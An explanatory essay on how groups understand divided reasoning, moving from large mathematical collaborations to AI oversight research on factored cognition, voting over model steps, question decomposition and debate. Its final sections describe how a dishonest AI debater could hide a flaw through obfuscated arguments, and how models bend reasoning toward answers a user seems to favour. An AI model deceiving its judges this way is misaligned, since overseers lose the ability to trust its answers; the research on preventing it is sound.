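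Review can miss errors, as it did in the OPERA collaboration in 2011. Its roughly 160 physicists timed neutrinos traveling 730 kilometers from CERN to a laboratory in Italy, and measured them arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The group spent months checking the result before announcing it, and a few members declined to sign the paper. The main cause was a badly connected fiber-optic cable in the timing system. Reading the written analysis could not have revealed the fault, because it described the cable as it should have been. The collaboration found the fault because it still had people who knew the timing system and could work out how a problem there would change the final number.

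### What people can know by relying on others

The philosopher John Hardwig raised this problem in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), using a particle physics paper with 99 authors. He said many of them would not know how someone had arrived at a particular number in it. Hardwig saw two ways to describe such cases. Either people can know something without having the evidence for it, because they have good reason to trust those who do, or the community knows it and no individual does. He later stressed that this trust depends on colleagues' honesty as well as their competence.

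The first description seems good enough for knowledge. A number theorist who cites the classification knows that it is true, or at least has excellent grounds for believing it, and she can do a lot with it. Many applications go through the list and check the 26 sporadic groups one at a time. But trusting Solomon doesn't let her do what he can do. If someone weakened an assumption in the Unbalanced Group Theorem and asked her what would go wrong, she would have to ask him. He could tell her his conclusion and perhaps some of his reasons, but she would have to work through those reasons before she could use them on a new case.

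Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla point out in *Accountability and values in radically collaborative research* (2014) that contributors to a large project make judgment calls as well as passing on facts. They decide, for example, how much doubtful data to throw out, and their interests and values can affect these choices. When the choices are spread over many people with different training, there may be nobody who can answer for the result. Winsberg and his coauthors think such projects need a model of the collaboration itself, including the contributors' interests and how these might affect the outcome.

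Internal review in physics partly does this, and the OPERA physicists who withheld their names refused to answer for a result they did not trust. The classification had nothing comparable, since readers of a paper often relied on its author's reputation. But being answerable for a result is different from understanding it. Two of OPERA's leaders resigned in 2012 after a divided vote of confidence, and nobody learned anything about neutrinos from their resignations. Accountability helps understanding only indirectly, by making it clear whom to ask about a choice.

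### Knowledge in fragments

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell prefer Hardwig's other description for the proof of the classification, though they agree that individuals can know the theorem by testimony. They distinguish knowing that the theorem is correct from knowing its proof. Knowing the proof involves understanding its shape and key steps and being able to carry out most of those steps. No individual knows the whole proof in this sense, but they argue that by 2004 the community of group theorists did. Each author knew and could teach her own part, and the people at the center of the project together knew how the parts fit. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell compare this to NASA knowing how to build a space shuttle because one employee can design the software and another can make the fuel.

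They don't treat the community as a single mind with its own beliefs and plans. Other philosophers disagree about whether only individual people have knowledge in such cases. Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, contrasts Karin Knorr-Cetina, who treats the collaboration as the knower, with Ronald Giere, who thinks a collaboration can produce knowledge without a collective knower. Kallestrup (2022), in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, takes the middle position that some group knowledge goes beyond what the members know and some doesn't.

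Combining fragments works reasonably well for knowing a proof, but less well for understanding why a theorem holds. The reports on 2, 3 and 5, for example, combined to give a proof but did not explain why those primes belong together. The fragments may also not fit together. Nie and colleagues found that sources on finite groups sometimes use the same name for different objects, or move between definitions without explaining why they agree. Two mathematicians could therefore each understand their own paper perfectly and still be wrong about whether one paper supplies what the other needs.

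### Can the group explain, adapt and repair the proof?

Kenneth Boyd's *Group Understanding* (2021) distinguishes two views of when a group understands something. On a deflationary view, most or all of its members have to understand it. On an inflationary view, the group's understanding doesn't depend only on whether its members understand. The deflationary view implies that group theorists as a community don't understand the proof of the classification, since hardly any of them understands all of it. But it also implies that a community with four excellent experts is no better off than one with none, which can't be right if we care about what the community can do.

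In *Collective Understanding* (2020), Sven Delarivière argues that a group can understand something, and he ties understanding to abilities, which makes the question easier to test. If the members of a group can explain, adapt and repair a result by working together, there seems to be little reason to deny that the group understands it just because no single member has the whole ability. A single person also needs paper, books and time to answer a hard question about a long proof.

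By these tests the group theorists did fairly well. They could explain the plan, and four of them wrote it down. They adapted many of the arguments for the second-generation proof and repaired the quasithin case, although the repair took more than twenty years. But having a hundred members who each knew a part was not enough to do any of this. Aschbacher and Smith had to know what the rest of the proof needed from the quasithin case before they could supply it. When Axiom got stuck on Walter's argument, it went to two of the four people Scientific American had expressed concern about eleven years earlier, and one of them had proposed the useful theory fifty years before.

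A few people who know how the parts fit together therefore seem to matter far out of proportion to their number. They need to recognize which part a problem belongs to, who or what might help with it, and what else would change if somebody fixed it, but they don't need to remember every detail. The OPERA physicists also did this when they traced a 60-nanosecond discrepancy to a cable. If such people leave, the others may still know every part, but they will find it much harder to use one part to repair another.

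Habgood-Coote and Tanswell mention in a footnote that some parts of the classification may already have had no living expert by 2004. If so, they suggest, we would have to count the dead as members of the community that knows the proof. This may be acceptable for knowledge, since a library can preserve what a dead author proved, but it doesn't work for abilities, because dead mathematicians such as Gorenstein can't answer new questions.

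The formal proof makes some of this loss less serious. It records every assumption, and anyone can now look up which theorems a step depends on, so a change that breaks a later argument will no longer go unnoticed. Newcomers can also recover at least some of what the experts knew, since Axiom's mathematicians found the shorter way around Walter's gap in methods from the original project. But Lyons and Solomon had already helped them by then, and we don't know how long it would have taken without that help.

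## Do open collaborations with many small contributions produce understanding?

Specialists classified the finite simple groups, each taking on a large piece of the problem. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, asked on his blog whether a crowd could solve a problem that doesn't split into such pieces. He proposed letting anyone join in, keeping comments short, and welcoming half-formed ideas.

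Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* reprints most of Gowers's proposal. Gowers thought that a larger group was more likely to have a lucky idea, and that its members would know different tricks, so one might already know something that another would need weeks to find out. His ideal was a solution "with no single individual having to think all that hard", because a kind of super-mathematician, made up of bits of many people's brains, would do the hard thinking. He also wanted any technical result to be a short statement that others could use without understanding its proof, which makes it an interface in Avigad's sense.

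Taken literally, this plan could lead to a proof that nobody understands, because no participant would have done enough of the thinking.

### The first Polymath project

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about a kind of tic-tac-toe. We label the squares of an ordinary board 11, 12, 13, 21 and so on, by row and column. To get a line, we take a pattern such as 1x, x2 or xx and replace x with 1, 2 and 3. Rows and columns are lines, and so is the diagonal 11, 22, 33, but the other diagonal isn't. We can mark six of the nine squares without completing a line, for example all except 11, 23 and 32. Boards with more dimensions have longer labels. The theorem states that the largest share of squares we can mark without completing a line falls toward zero as the number of dimensions grows.

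Mathematicians had known since 1991 that this was true, but the existing proof used sophisticated tools from other branches of mathematics, according to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof, and within six weeks he announced that the group had found one. He and Michael Nielsen later counted 27 people and about 800 mathematical comments over 37 days. The main idea of the proof is that a set of squares with no line fills a noticeably larger share of some smaller board inside the big one than of the big board itself. Repeating this step would eventually push the share above 100 percent. The group also extended the proof from three symbols to any number of symbols, which is a good sign that somebody understood it.

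Most of the work came from a few people. Barany, in *'But this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions'*, describes participants ranging from amateurs to elite professionals, but Scientific American found it a little disappointing that just six professional mathematicians had done most of the work. *Polymath*, a 2009 blog post, quotes Gowers as saying that the contributors had settled down to a handful, all of whom he knew personally.

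Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur mapped 1,228 comments and ranked them by their importance to the final proof. Gowers and Terence Tao wrote the most comments, and theirs were among the most highly rated. Some people who commented only a few times also had a large influence, and academic seniority did not determine whose comments mattered. Nielsen had described a similar pattern in open-source software, where one-line changes are the most common but larger ones account for most of the code.

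The super-mathematician was therefore mostly a few mathematicians reading one another's comments. In an article excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009), Gowers and Nielsen compare the blogs and wiki to a shared short-term memory. The participants divided the thinking, but they could all see the same information. If the workers who checked 2, 3 and 5 had posted their results on a blog like this, someone who knew Fermat's little theorem might have recognized the pattern.

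People who hadn't followed the discussion had a harder time understanding the argument, because it was scattered across hundreds of comments. The group took until October to turn it into a conventional paper, which it published under the name D.H.J. Polymath.

### What Scholze learned about his own proof

In a formalization project, contributors don't need to follow the whole discussion. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a blueprint tool, made by Patrick Massot and others, that many Lean projects use to organize their work. The tool links each definition and lemma in ordinary language to its Lean version, and draws a color-coded graph showing which statements depend on which others and which are finished. A contributor can pick any unfinished lemma and prove it without knowing the rest of the argument, as in Flyspeck.

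A good example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which began in December 2020 when Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked for help formalizing a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem is about "liquid vector spaces", part of their attempt to treat real analysis with the methods of algebra. Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof. He believed that nobody else had dared to go through the details, and he still had small doubts. In May 2021 volunteers led by Johan Commelin finished formalizing the part that worried Scholze most, and in July 2022 they finished the whole theorem.

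They had to prove Gordan's lemma, among other results. In two dimensions, it concerns the whole-number points in a wedge between two rays from the origin, where each ray passes through another whole-number point. According to the lemma, finitely many of the points in the wedge generate all the others by addition. Between the rays through (1, 0) and (1, 2), for example, every whole-number point is a sum of copies of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). A person could prove this lemma without knowing what a liquid vector space is.

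In *Half a year of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2021), a post on the Xena blog, Scholze wrote that when he asked for help, he had not understood why his own argument worked, and in particular why it had to replace the real numbers with certain series that have whole-number coefficients. The team needed a good deal of convex geometry for Gordan's lemma, and this made him realize that the argument turns a nonconvex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers.

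A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In the original problem, the size of a pair of numbers (x, y) is a sum of powers of their absolute values, such as √|x| + √|y|. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but the point halfway between them has size about 1.41, so the pairs of size at most 1 don't form a convex set. The series, like binary expansions, represent a real number as a sum of whole-number multiples of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. We can measure the size of a series by multiplying the absolute value of each coefficient by a fixed weight and adding the results. The average of two series is then never larger than the larger of the two, so this measure avoids the difficulty with convexity.

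Commelin also improved the proof by replacing a complicated construction, which mathematicians knew to exist but had not written out, with a simpler, explicit one. Scholze reports that he had been unable to keep all the objects in the proof in mind at once. Commelin told him that while formalizing the hardest part he could see only one or two steps ahead and relied on Lean to show him the current goal.

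This is the best evidence that dividing a proof can increase understanding. Scholze's account is a self-report, but he gives a reason that other mathematicians can examine, and Commelin's substitute shows that Commelin knew what the original construction was for. We can't tell how much of the benefit came from the division itself, because other people's work also kept drawing Scholze back to the details for months, as it had with Hales. The benefit also depended on what the learner already knew. Scholze could connect Gordan's lemma to the rest of the proof because he had designed it, but a volunteer who knew only the lemma could not have made that connection.

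### Twenty-two million small questions

In September 2024 Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, which had no existing proof to formalize. It concerned operations, rules that combine two elements of a set into one, as addition does. A law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as x * y = y * x. The participants took all 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and asked, for every ordered pair, whether the first law implies the second. For instance, the commutative law does not imply the associative law, because averaging two numbers satisfies the first but not the second. The average of 0 and 0, averaged with 4, is 2, but 0 averaged with the average of 0 and 4 is 1.

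There are 22,028,942 such questions. More than fifty people worked on them, and by April 2025 they had answered every one and checked the proofs in Lean. About 37 percent of the implications are true. Only 10,657 of these needed a separate proof, because the rest follow by chaining implications together or reversing the order of multiplication. Automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by applying logical rules, could find all of the separate proofs. The participants disproved about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications with just 524 multiplication tables, which they found by trying every operation on up to four elements.

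That left harder cases for people. Perhaps two dozen needed delicate constructions of their own, and the hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. The language models of the time helped write code for the project's websites and complete lines of Lean. ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every question about what one law implies, but it and similar models helped little with most of the difficult implications.

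Participants could explain some of the results very well. One of the laws is

x = y * ((y * (x * z)) * z)

It states that four moves bring us back to x: multiply by z on the right, by y on the left, by z on the right again and by y on the left again. In a finite set this is possible only if every move is reversible, so we can start the cycle one move later and still get back to where we started. If we do this with y and z both equal to x, we get another of the laws:

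x = (x * ((x * x) * x)) * x

In an infinite set, the moves need not be reversible. For example, an operation on the integers can be defined by x * y = 2x − y/2, with y/2 rounded down. It satisfies the first law but not the second, because the right side of the second law is 0 when x is 1. Someone who has followed this argument knows why the implication holds for finite sets and why it fails for infinite ones.

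A multiplication table from a brute-force search is less informative, because it proves that an implication is false but may not suggest what would happen with a slightly different law. The provers' output could also be hard to learn from. One law, x = (y * x) * ((x * z) * z), holds only if the set has a single element, and every known proof came from a computer until participants reworked one into a form people can read. For finite sets, the participants could not settle whether one particular law implies another (or the mirror image of that question). They suspect that it doesn't, but most of their methods for building counterexamples don't work in this case.

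The order in which participants tried things also affected what they learned. For one law, they developed a theory that included a kind of unique factorization, like the factorization of whole numbers into primes. Others later found finite counterexamples that made this theory unnecessary. Bolan and colleagues write that nobody would have found the theory if those counterexamples had come first. They also think they may have missed some interesting human-readable proofs by using automated provers so early. This drawback of getting answers quickly is hard to measure because nobody knows which proofs they missed.

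A small neural network could predict whether the implications were true. After training on 0.5 percent of them, with another 0.5 percent used for tuning, it classified 98.9 percent of the rest correctly, while always answering "false" would be right about 63 percent of the time. The network gave no reasons for its answers, although prediction is normally a sign of understanding. The researchers thought that learning to chain implications together probably couldn't explain such high accuracy on its own, but they had not run a proposed control experiment.

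Nobody followed all of this work, including the organizer, who wrote on the fourth day that there was a lot of activity he was not fully aware of (Tao, 2024, *Thoughts and impressions thread*). Another participant, Yakov Pechersky, asked whether people would prefer a complete diagram of the implications that came from a "total black box" or a good framework for contributing but no diagram. Tao would have chosen the framework, but he thought the project could have both, because people could document each automated method in the blueprint. They did so for many of the methods, and the blueprint became the only comprehensive record of the techniques.

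In March 2026 Tao and Damek Davis announced a contest to condense the results further. Contestants had to write a cheat sheet of at most 10 kilobytes that would help cheap AI models decide whether one law implies another (*Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, What's new, 2026). Without help the models did no better than chance, and early cheat sheets raised their accuracy to 55–60 percent. A short list of useful patterns would be a kind of overview, but a model can guess correctly from patterns that don't explain the answer. The organizers planned a second stage in which models would also have to give a proof or a counterexample.

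### The fifth Busy Beaver number

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It moves along an endless tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols, and a small table determines each step from the symbol it reads and its current state. The fifth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that a machine with five states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it stops. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is the maximum requires showing that every such machine that runs longer never stops.

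Earlier attempts were hard for others to check. In his 1983 proof for four states, Allen Brady examined printouts of the last machines until he was satisfied that none would stop. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, released a program that he said settled all but 43 of the five-state machines, but its roughly 6,000 lines of code were undocumented.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, describe how an online community completed this work. Tristan Stérin started the community in 2022, and hundreds of people took part, mostly students and people in software jobs with no academic affiliation. They reduced the number of machines to check from 16.7 trillion to 181,385,789 by skipping those that differ from others only in irrelevant ways. They then wrote programs called deciders, each of which can determine whether the machines in a large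 family halt.

Most of the deciders look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. Suppose a machine's first rule is to move right and stay in the same state when it reads a 0. On a blank tape it will read only 0s, so it will move right forever. The sets for other machines are much more complicated, but the reasoning is the same. A simplified and improved version of a technique from Georgiev's program settled more than 99 percent of the machines that don't simply loop.

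Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. In *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, Xu (2024) gives a proof for one of the two machines that the community considered hardest. Xu describes the tape with a short list of numbers and works out the rules for how the list changes. The formal version of this proof is almost 7,000 lines long. Blanchard and colleagues describe the machine as a disguised Gray code, a way of counting that changes one digit at a time. A reader can therefore understand what this machine does, but it is only one of 181 million.

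At first the community required each algorithm's author to explain in ordinary language why it was correct, and an independent contributor to reproduce it. Then, in spring 2024, a contributor known as mxdys surprised the others with a Coq proof that covered every machine. The proof combined two years of the community's work with many new ideas and made the old checking process unnecessary. Blanchard and colleagues wrote their paper as a "human readable" version of this proof.

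Participants can explain how the deciders work and why a complete list of machines is enough. The winning machine runs for 47,176,870 steps, and there may be no deeper reason for that number. Participants also know where their methods have difficulty. One six-state machine, called Antihydra, starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd one with (3x − 1)/2, which gives 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. This almost certainly never happens, but proving it looks as hard as some famous unsolved problems about similar sequences.

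### Who understood more than their own part?

| Project | Who had an overview | Readable account | Signs of wider understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polymath | The few people who followed most of the discussion | A paper, several months later | The group extended the proof to any number of symbols |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Scholze and Commelin | A blueprint of the proof | Scholze found a reason the proof works, and Commelin simplified it |
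| Equational Theories Project | The maintainers, for the methods but not for every proof | A blueprint and a paper on the methods | Some participants adapted others' constructions to new laws |
| Fifth Busy Beaver number | mxdys and the most active participants | A paper on the whole proof, and Xu's on one machine | mxdys reused and improved other people's deciders |

None of these projects tested whether contributors understood more than their own part, so the evidence comes from how people used one another's work. Zoltan Kocsis, writing in the thread that Tao started, recalls failing to find counterexamples for one law and then watching five others develop the techniques that succeeded. He later modified one of those techniques to settle the remaining questions about three other laws, which he could hardly have done without understanding the technique.

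Other contributors did not need to learn that much. Bolan and colleagues say their project succeeded partly because a person could work on a few implications with a single technique and ignore everything else. The Busy Beaver community made everything public, but its discussion contained 135,000 messages, too many for access alone to help much, and many newcomers said they felt overwhelmed.

Keeping an overview took deliberate work, which left the maintainers less time for the proofs. Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers to the senior scientists on a large experiment, who need to understand the big picture but spend most of their time organizing other people's tasks. After little more than two weeks, Shreyas Srinivas, one of the maintainers, called the role a full-time job and said it left little time to get deeply involved in individual problems.

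## What have experiments with divided reasoning found?

The maintainers of the Equational Theories Project spent much of their time keeping track of the whole project. AI safety researchers have asked whether a group could do hard reasoning without anyone keeping track of the whole. *Factored Cognition*, a project description from the research nonprofit Ought, proposes combining small contributions from workers "who don't know the big picture".

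Factored cognition means solving a hard reasoning task by dividing it into many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by a worker with little context. Ought explains it with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes at a computer, a person can look up facts and do calculations, but she can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. In the thought experiment, she can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who also get 15 minutes each but work so fast that she sees their answers at once. If each copy can use 100 more copies, and each of those another 100, over a million copies work for a total of about 250,000 hours. That is more than 120 years of full-time work, done without anyone spending more than 15 minutes on it.

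If AI systems did these tasks, a person could judge whether a system had done any one of them well. In a later tutorial, also called *Factored Cognition*, Ought contrasts this with training a system only on its final results. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic expressed a stronger hope that every answer people rely on would trace back to a setting in which a human "fully understood why that answer is correct".

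A person who can judge each step can trust the whole only if errors don't accumulate. Most of the experiments have been about this problem, and far fewer about whether anyone understands the answer.

### How errors add up, and how voting helps

If a worker gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a single wrong step ruins the result, the chance of a correct result after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. After 1,000 steps it is about 0.00004, the same as the chance that Simon's watchmaker Tempus adds 1,000 parts without an interruption.

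Hora's solution was to finish small pieces and put them aside. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) make each piece a single step. For each step, they ask a language model the same question repeatedly, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

Suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one, that the votes are independent, and that each vote is right with probability p. Any series of votes that the right answer wins has k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a series that the wrong answer wins, and the original series is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it equals the odds that the right answer wins. With p = 0.99, a single vote has odds of 99 to 1, and requiring a lead of three votes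 raises them to 99³, or 970,299 to 1.

| Lead required | 100 steps, 1 error in 100 votes | A million steps, 1 error in 100 votes | A million steps, 1 error in 1,000 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no real vote) | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 99% | almost 0 | 37% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 36% | 99.9% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 99% | over 99.99% |

The percentages are the chance of getting every step right. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Larger pieces would require many more votes, because two agents that each make a long series of decisions will rarely agree on all of them.

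However, voting amplifies whichever answer the voters tend to give, even if it is wrong. If they get a particular step right only 40 percent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct result to 23 percent. One misleading step can therefore ruin a long task, no matter how reliable the other steps are.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Leading models of 2025, working alone, usually failed beyond five or six disks.

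The researchers used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and required a lead of three votes. Each agent made one move. It received a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and gave the next move and the resulting position. The system made every move correctly.

The votes were not fully independent. A few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had noticed that a model tends to write longer answers when its reasoning goes wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with around one in a thousand for shorter ones. The researchers therefore threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

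This experiment measured only how accurately instructions were followed. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight, by which they mean coming up with ideas and plans, and they deliberately tested only execution. The two can be very different in this puzzle. A well-known strategy for an even number of disks alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Anyone can follow this rule by looking at the current position and the last move, without understanding why the stack ends up on the correct peg.

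A better explanation is that we move the top 19 of the 20 disks to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, and then move the 19 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so 21 disks need 2,097,151. This also divides the task into parts, but unlike the million single moves, which are much easier to check, these parts follow the reason the method works.

### Judging an argument without reading the source

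Most reasoning doesn't come with a strategy that makes every step easy. Ought (2020) tried a less mechanical task with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that the expert considered at least 90 percent likely to be either true or false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

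Judges who hadn't read the review saw one step at a time. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a subclaim was given the quotations. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

The researchers analyzed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims, and collected 2,722 judgments, including some from judges who saw no evidence and did no better than chance. With the most favorable settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69 percent. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results. The settings used nearly the lowest estimate for each step, so one skeptical judge could cause an argument to be rejected. When the researchers used the median estimate and required it to exceed 75 percent, accuracy fell to 55 percent. Rejecting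 every claim would have been right 51 percent of the time. They also couldn't show that arguments with subclaims worked better than ones that went straight from quotations to the main claim.

The mistakes are more informative than these percentages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations seemed like good evidence, since the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". But the reviewer meant immature adults. A reader of the whole review could tell this from several remarks, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college, but no short quotation could correct the impression. In other cases, judges didn't notice that evidence was missing. One argument established that a reviewer was excited to see a film spread despite a ban in China, and that the film made political statements. It didn't establish that the reviewer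 was glad those statements were spreading, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic take on history.

Ought measured accuracy in this experiment. The judges explained their estimates in writing, but nobody tested whether the judges, or anyone who combined their estimates, understood why a claim about a review was true. The researchers hoped that larger arguments with simpler steps would do better. Such arguments might help with the missing evidence, but an argument about the "kids" would still need someone who had read enough of the review to know that their age was in doubt.

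### Articles and summaries by workers who never saw the whole

A group can sometimes produce something useful even when no worker has an overview. In *The Knowledge Accelerator*, Hahn, Chang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to research and write articles on questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain or what to do about a yellow light on a PlayStation 3. Spice (2016) explains in *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* that each worker handled a small segment, while a machine-learning program sorted their findings, assigned new tasks and worked out a structure for the article. Aniket Kittur, one of the researchers, who also studied the Polymath comments, thought it was often too much to expect one person to keep the big picture in mind.

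The system produced articles on 11 questions for about $100 each. Paid reviewers rated them significantly higher than comparison web pages, which included the top five Google results, except on travel. The ratings measured perceived quality, not accuracy or understanding. Still, an article about a drain is short enough that a reader can easily get the overview that none of its writers had, whereas someone reading a 200-terabyte proof can't.

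Errors were harder to control when the workers had to draw conclusions from one another's findings. In *Dropping the Baton* (2019), Li, Manns and colleagues gave 325 crowd workers small tasks that together should have solved a fictional terrorist plot, and studied how mistakes passed from one task to the next. They noted that most systems of this kind still needed experts to step in.

OpenAI used a similar division to help people judge AI work. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained the language model GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a novel, then to summarize those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People wrote sample summaries for the model to learn from and compared the ones it produced. They could judge summaries of longer parts quickly by relying on the model's summaries of the shorter parts instead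 of reading the whole book. The final summaries were usually sensible but matched the quality of human ones for only about 5 percent of books.

This experiment comes closer to testing checkability, because the researchers wanted to know whether dividing hard work makes it easier to supervise. It does, but a person who checks one level can't notice what an earlier level left out. For example, a clue in the second chapter may look unimportant to everyone who sees only that chapter. Models can now take in a whole novel at once, so nobody needs this method just to get a summary, but it's still hard for a person who hasn't read the novel to judge what the model writes about it.

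### Keeping the questions apart

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Checking this reasoning is of little use if the answer doesn't depend on it. In 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and other Anthropic researchers tested whether dividing the reasoning makes the answer depend on it more. Their paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model related to Claude 1.3. One question was whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In the factored method, the model first listed subquestions, such as how big a Great Dane is and how big a kangaroo's pouch is. It answered each in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and then used the answers to choose between yes and no.

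The researchers compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought and a version in which the model wrote and answered the subquestions in one continuous text. They called reasoning faithful if it reflected how the model reached its answer. To test for faithfulness, they added mistakes to the written reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. They also put misleading cues in the original question, such as a wrong answer that the user seemed to favor.

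| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Effect of misleading cues on accuracy | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Dividing the question was enough to make the model rely more on what it had written, but only separate contexts protected it from misleading cues. In a separate context, the model couldn't see which answer the user favored, so it couldn't distort a fact about kangaroos to support that answer. This isolation probably also explains much of the loss in accuracy, since the model couldn't see which details mattered to the original question.

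The study therefore measured accuracy and one condition for checkability, but it involved no human readers. Its accuracy figures come from a model that is long out of date, so they shouldn't be read as limits on current models. The trade-off is likely to persist, because hiding the question from any worker removes useful clues along with the source of bias.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the experiments so far, the people or programs dividing the work were trying to get the right answer. Someone who wants to defend a false answer can divide the work in a way that hides the flaw. This is a serious problem for debate, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debaters can focus on a single disputed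 step, so the judge doesn't have to check the rest.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One system says that a function returns the wrong value. The other defends the function by citing the documentation of a library it uses. The first replies that the company runs a different version of that library. A person can quickly check the version without understanding the program. If the debaters are good enough at finding each other's mistakes, the judge will usually reach the right verdict, but she won't know why the program works. Bowman also favored debate, but he hoped for full understanding, and the judge in this example understands only the last step.

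Debate also fails if the honest side can't find the mistake in the other side's argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what researchers now call obfuscated arguments, after studying debates between people. Each step looks sound, and although both debaters may know the argument has a flaw, neither can find it.

Fermat's little theorem helps show how this can happen. It implies that if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. For a product of two enormous primes, a similar test is still quick, but no known method finds the factors efficiently. A dishonest debater can therefore claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but she would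 have to factor the number to say which.

Random checks don't help much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and a judge examines 20, she has a 2 percent chance of finding it. She also can't reject a long argument just because an opponent suspects a hidden flaw, since a dishonest opponent can claim the same about a correct one. The error in Walter's part of the classification of finite simple groups stayed in the literature for forty years, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

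Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. The prover gains in proportion to the estimate's error if she was right about its direction, and loses if she was wrong.

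Suppose the prover divides a false claim into four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a one-in-four chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator is off by only 1/4. If she divides that subclaim in the same way, he will be off by 1/16 in the next round, so she can't gain much from a flaw that she can't find herself.

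Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this, on average, with computing power comparable to the prover's. The number of subclaims in each round has to be small, because the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten.

Honest provers can also lose, because the estimator can defeat a fragile argument by slightly lowering the probabilities it assigns to many of its subclaims. A correct argument wins only if it is stable, meaning that if each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's is at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If a random ten are wrong, the majority is certain to disappear, but each of the 40 studies has only a 1/4 chance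 of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

An ordinary proof is much less stable because it depends on every step. If exactly one of 1,000 steps is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each step has only a 1/1,000 chance of being wrong. The proof is still certain to fail, so ρ is 1,000. The method saves a lot of work over checking the complete argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. It therefore helps little with most proofs, which a proof assistant can check in full anyway, and more with questions that people settle by weighing many pieces of evidence.

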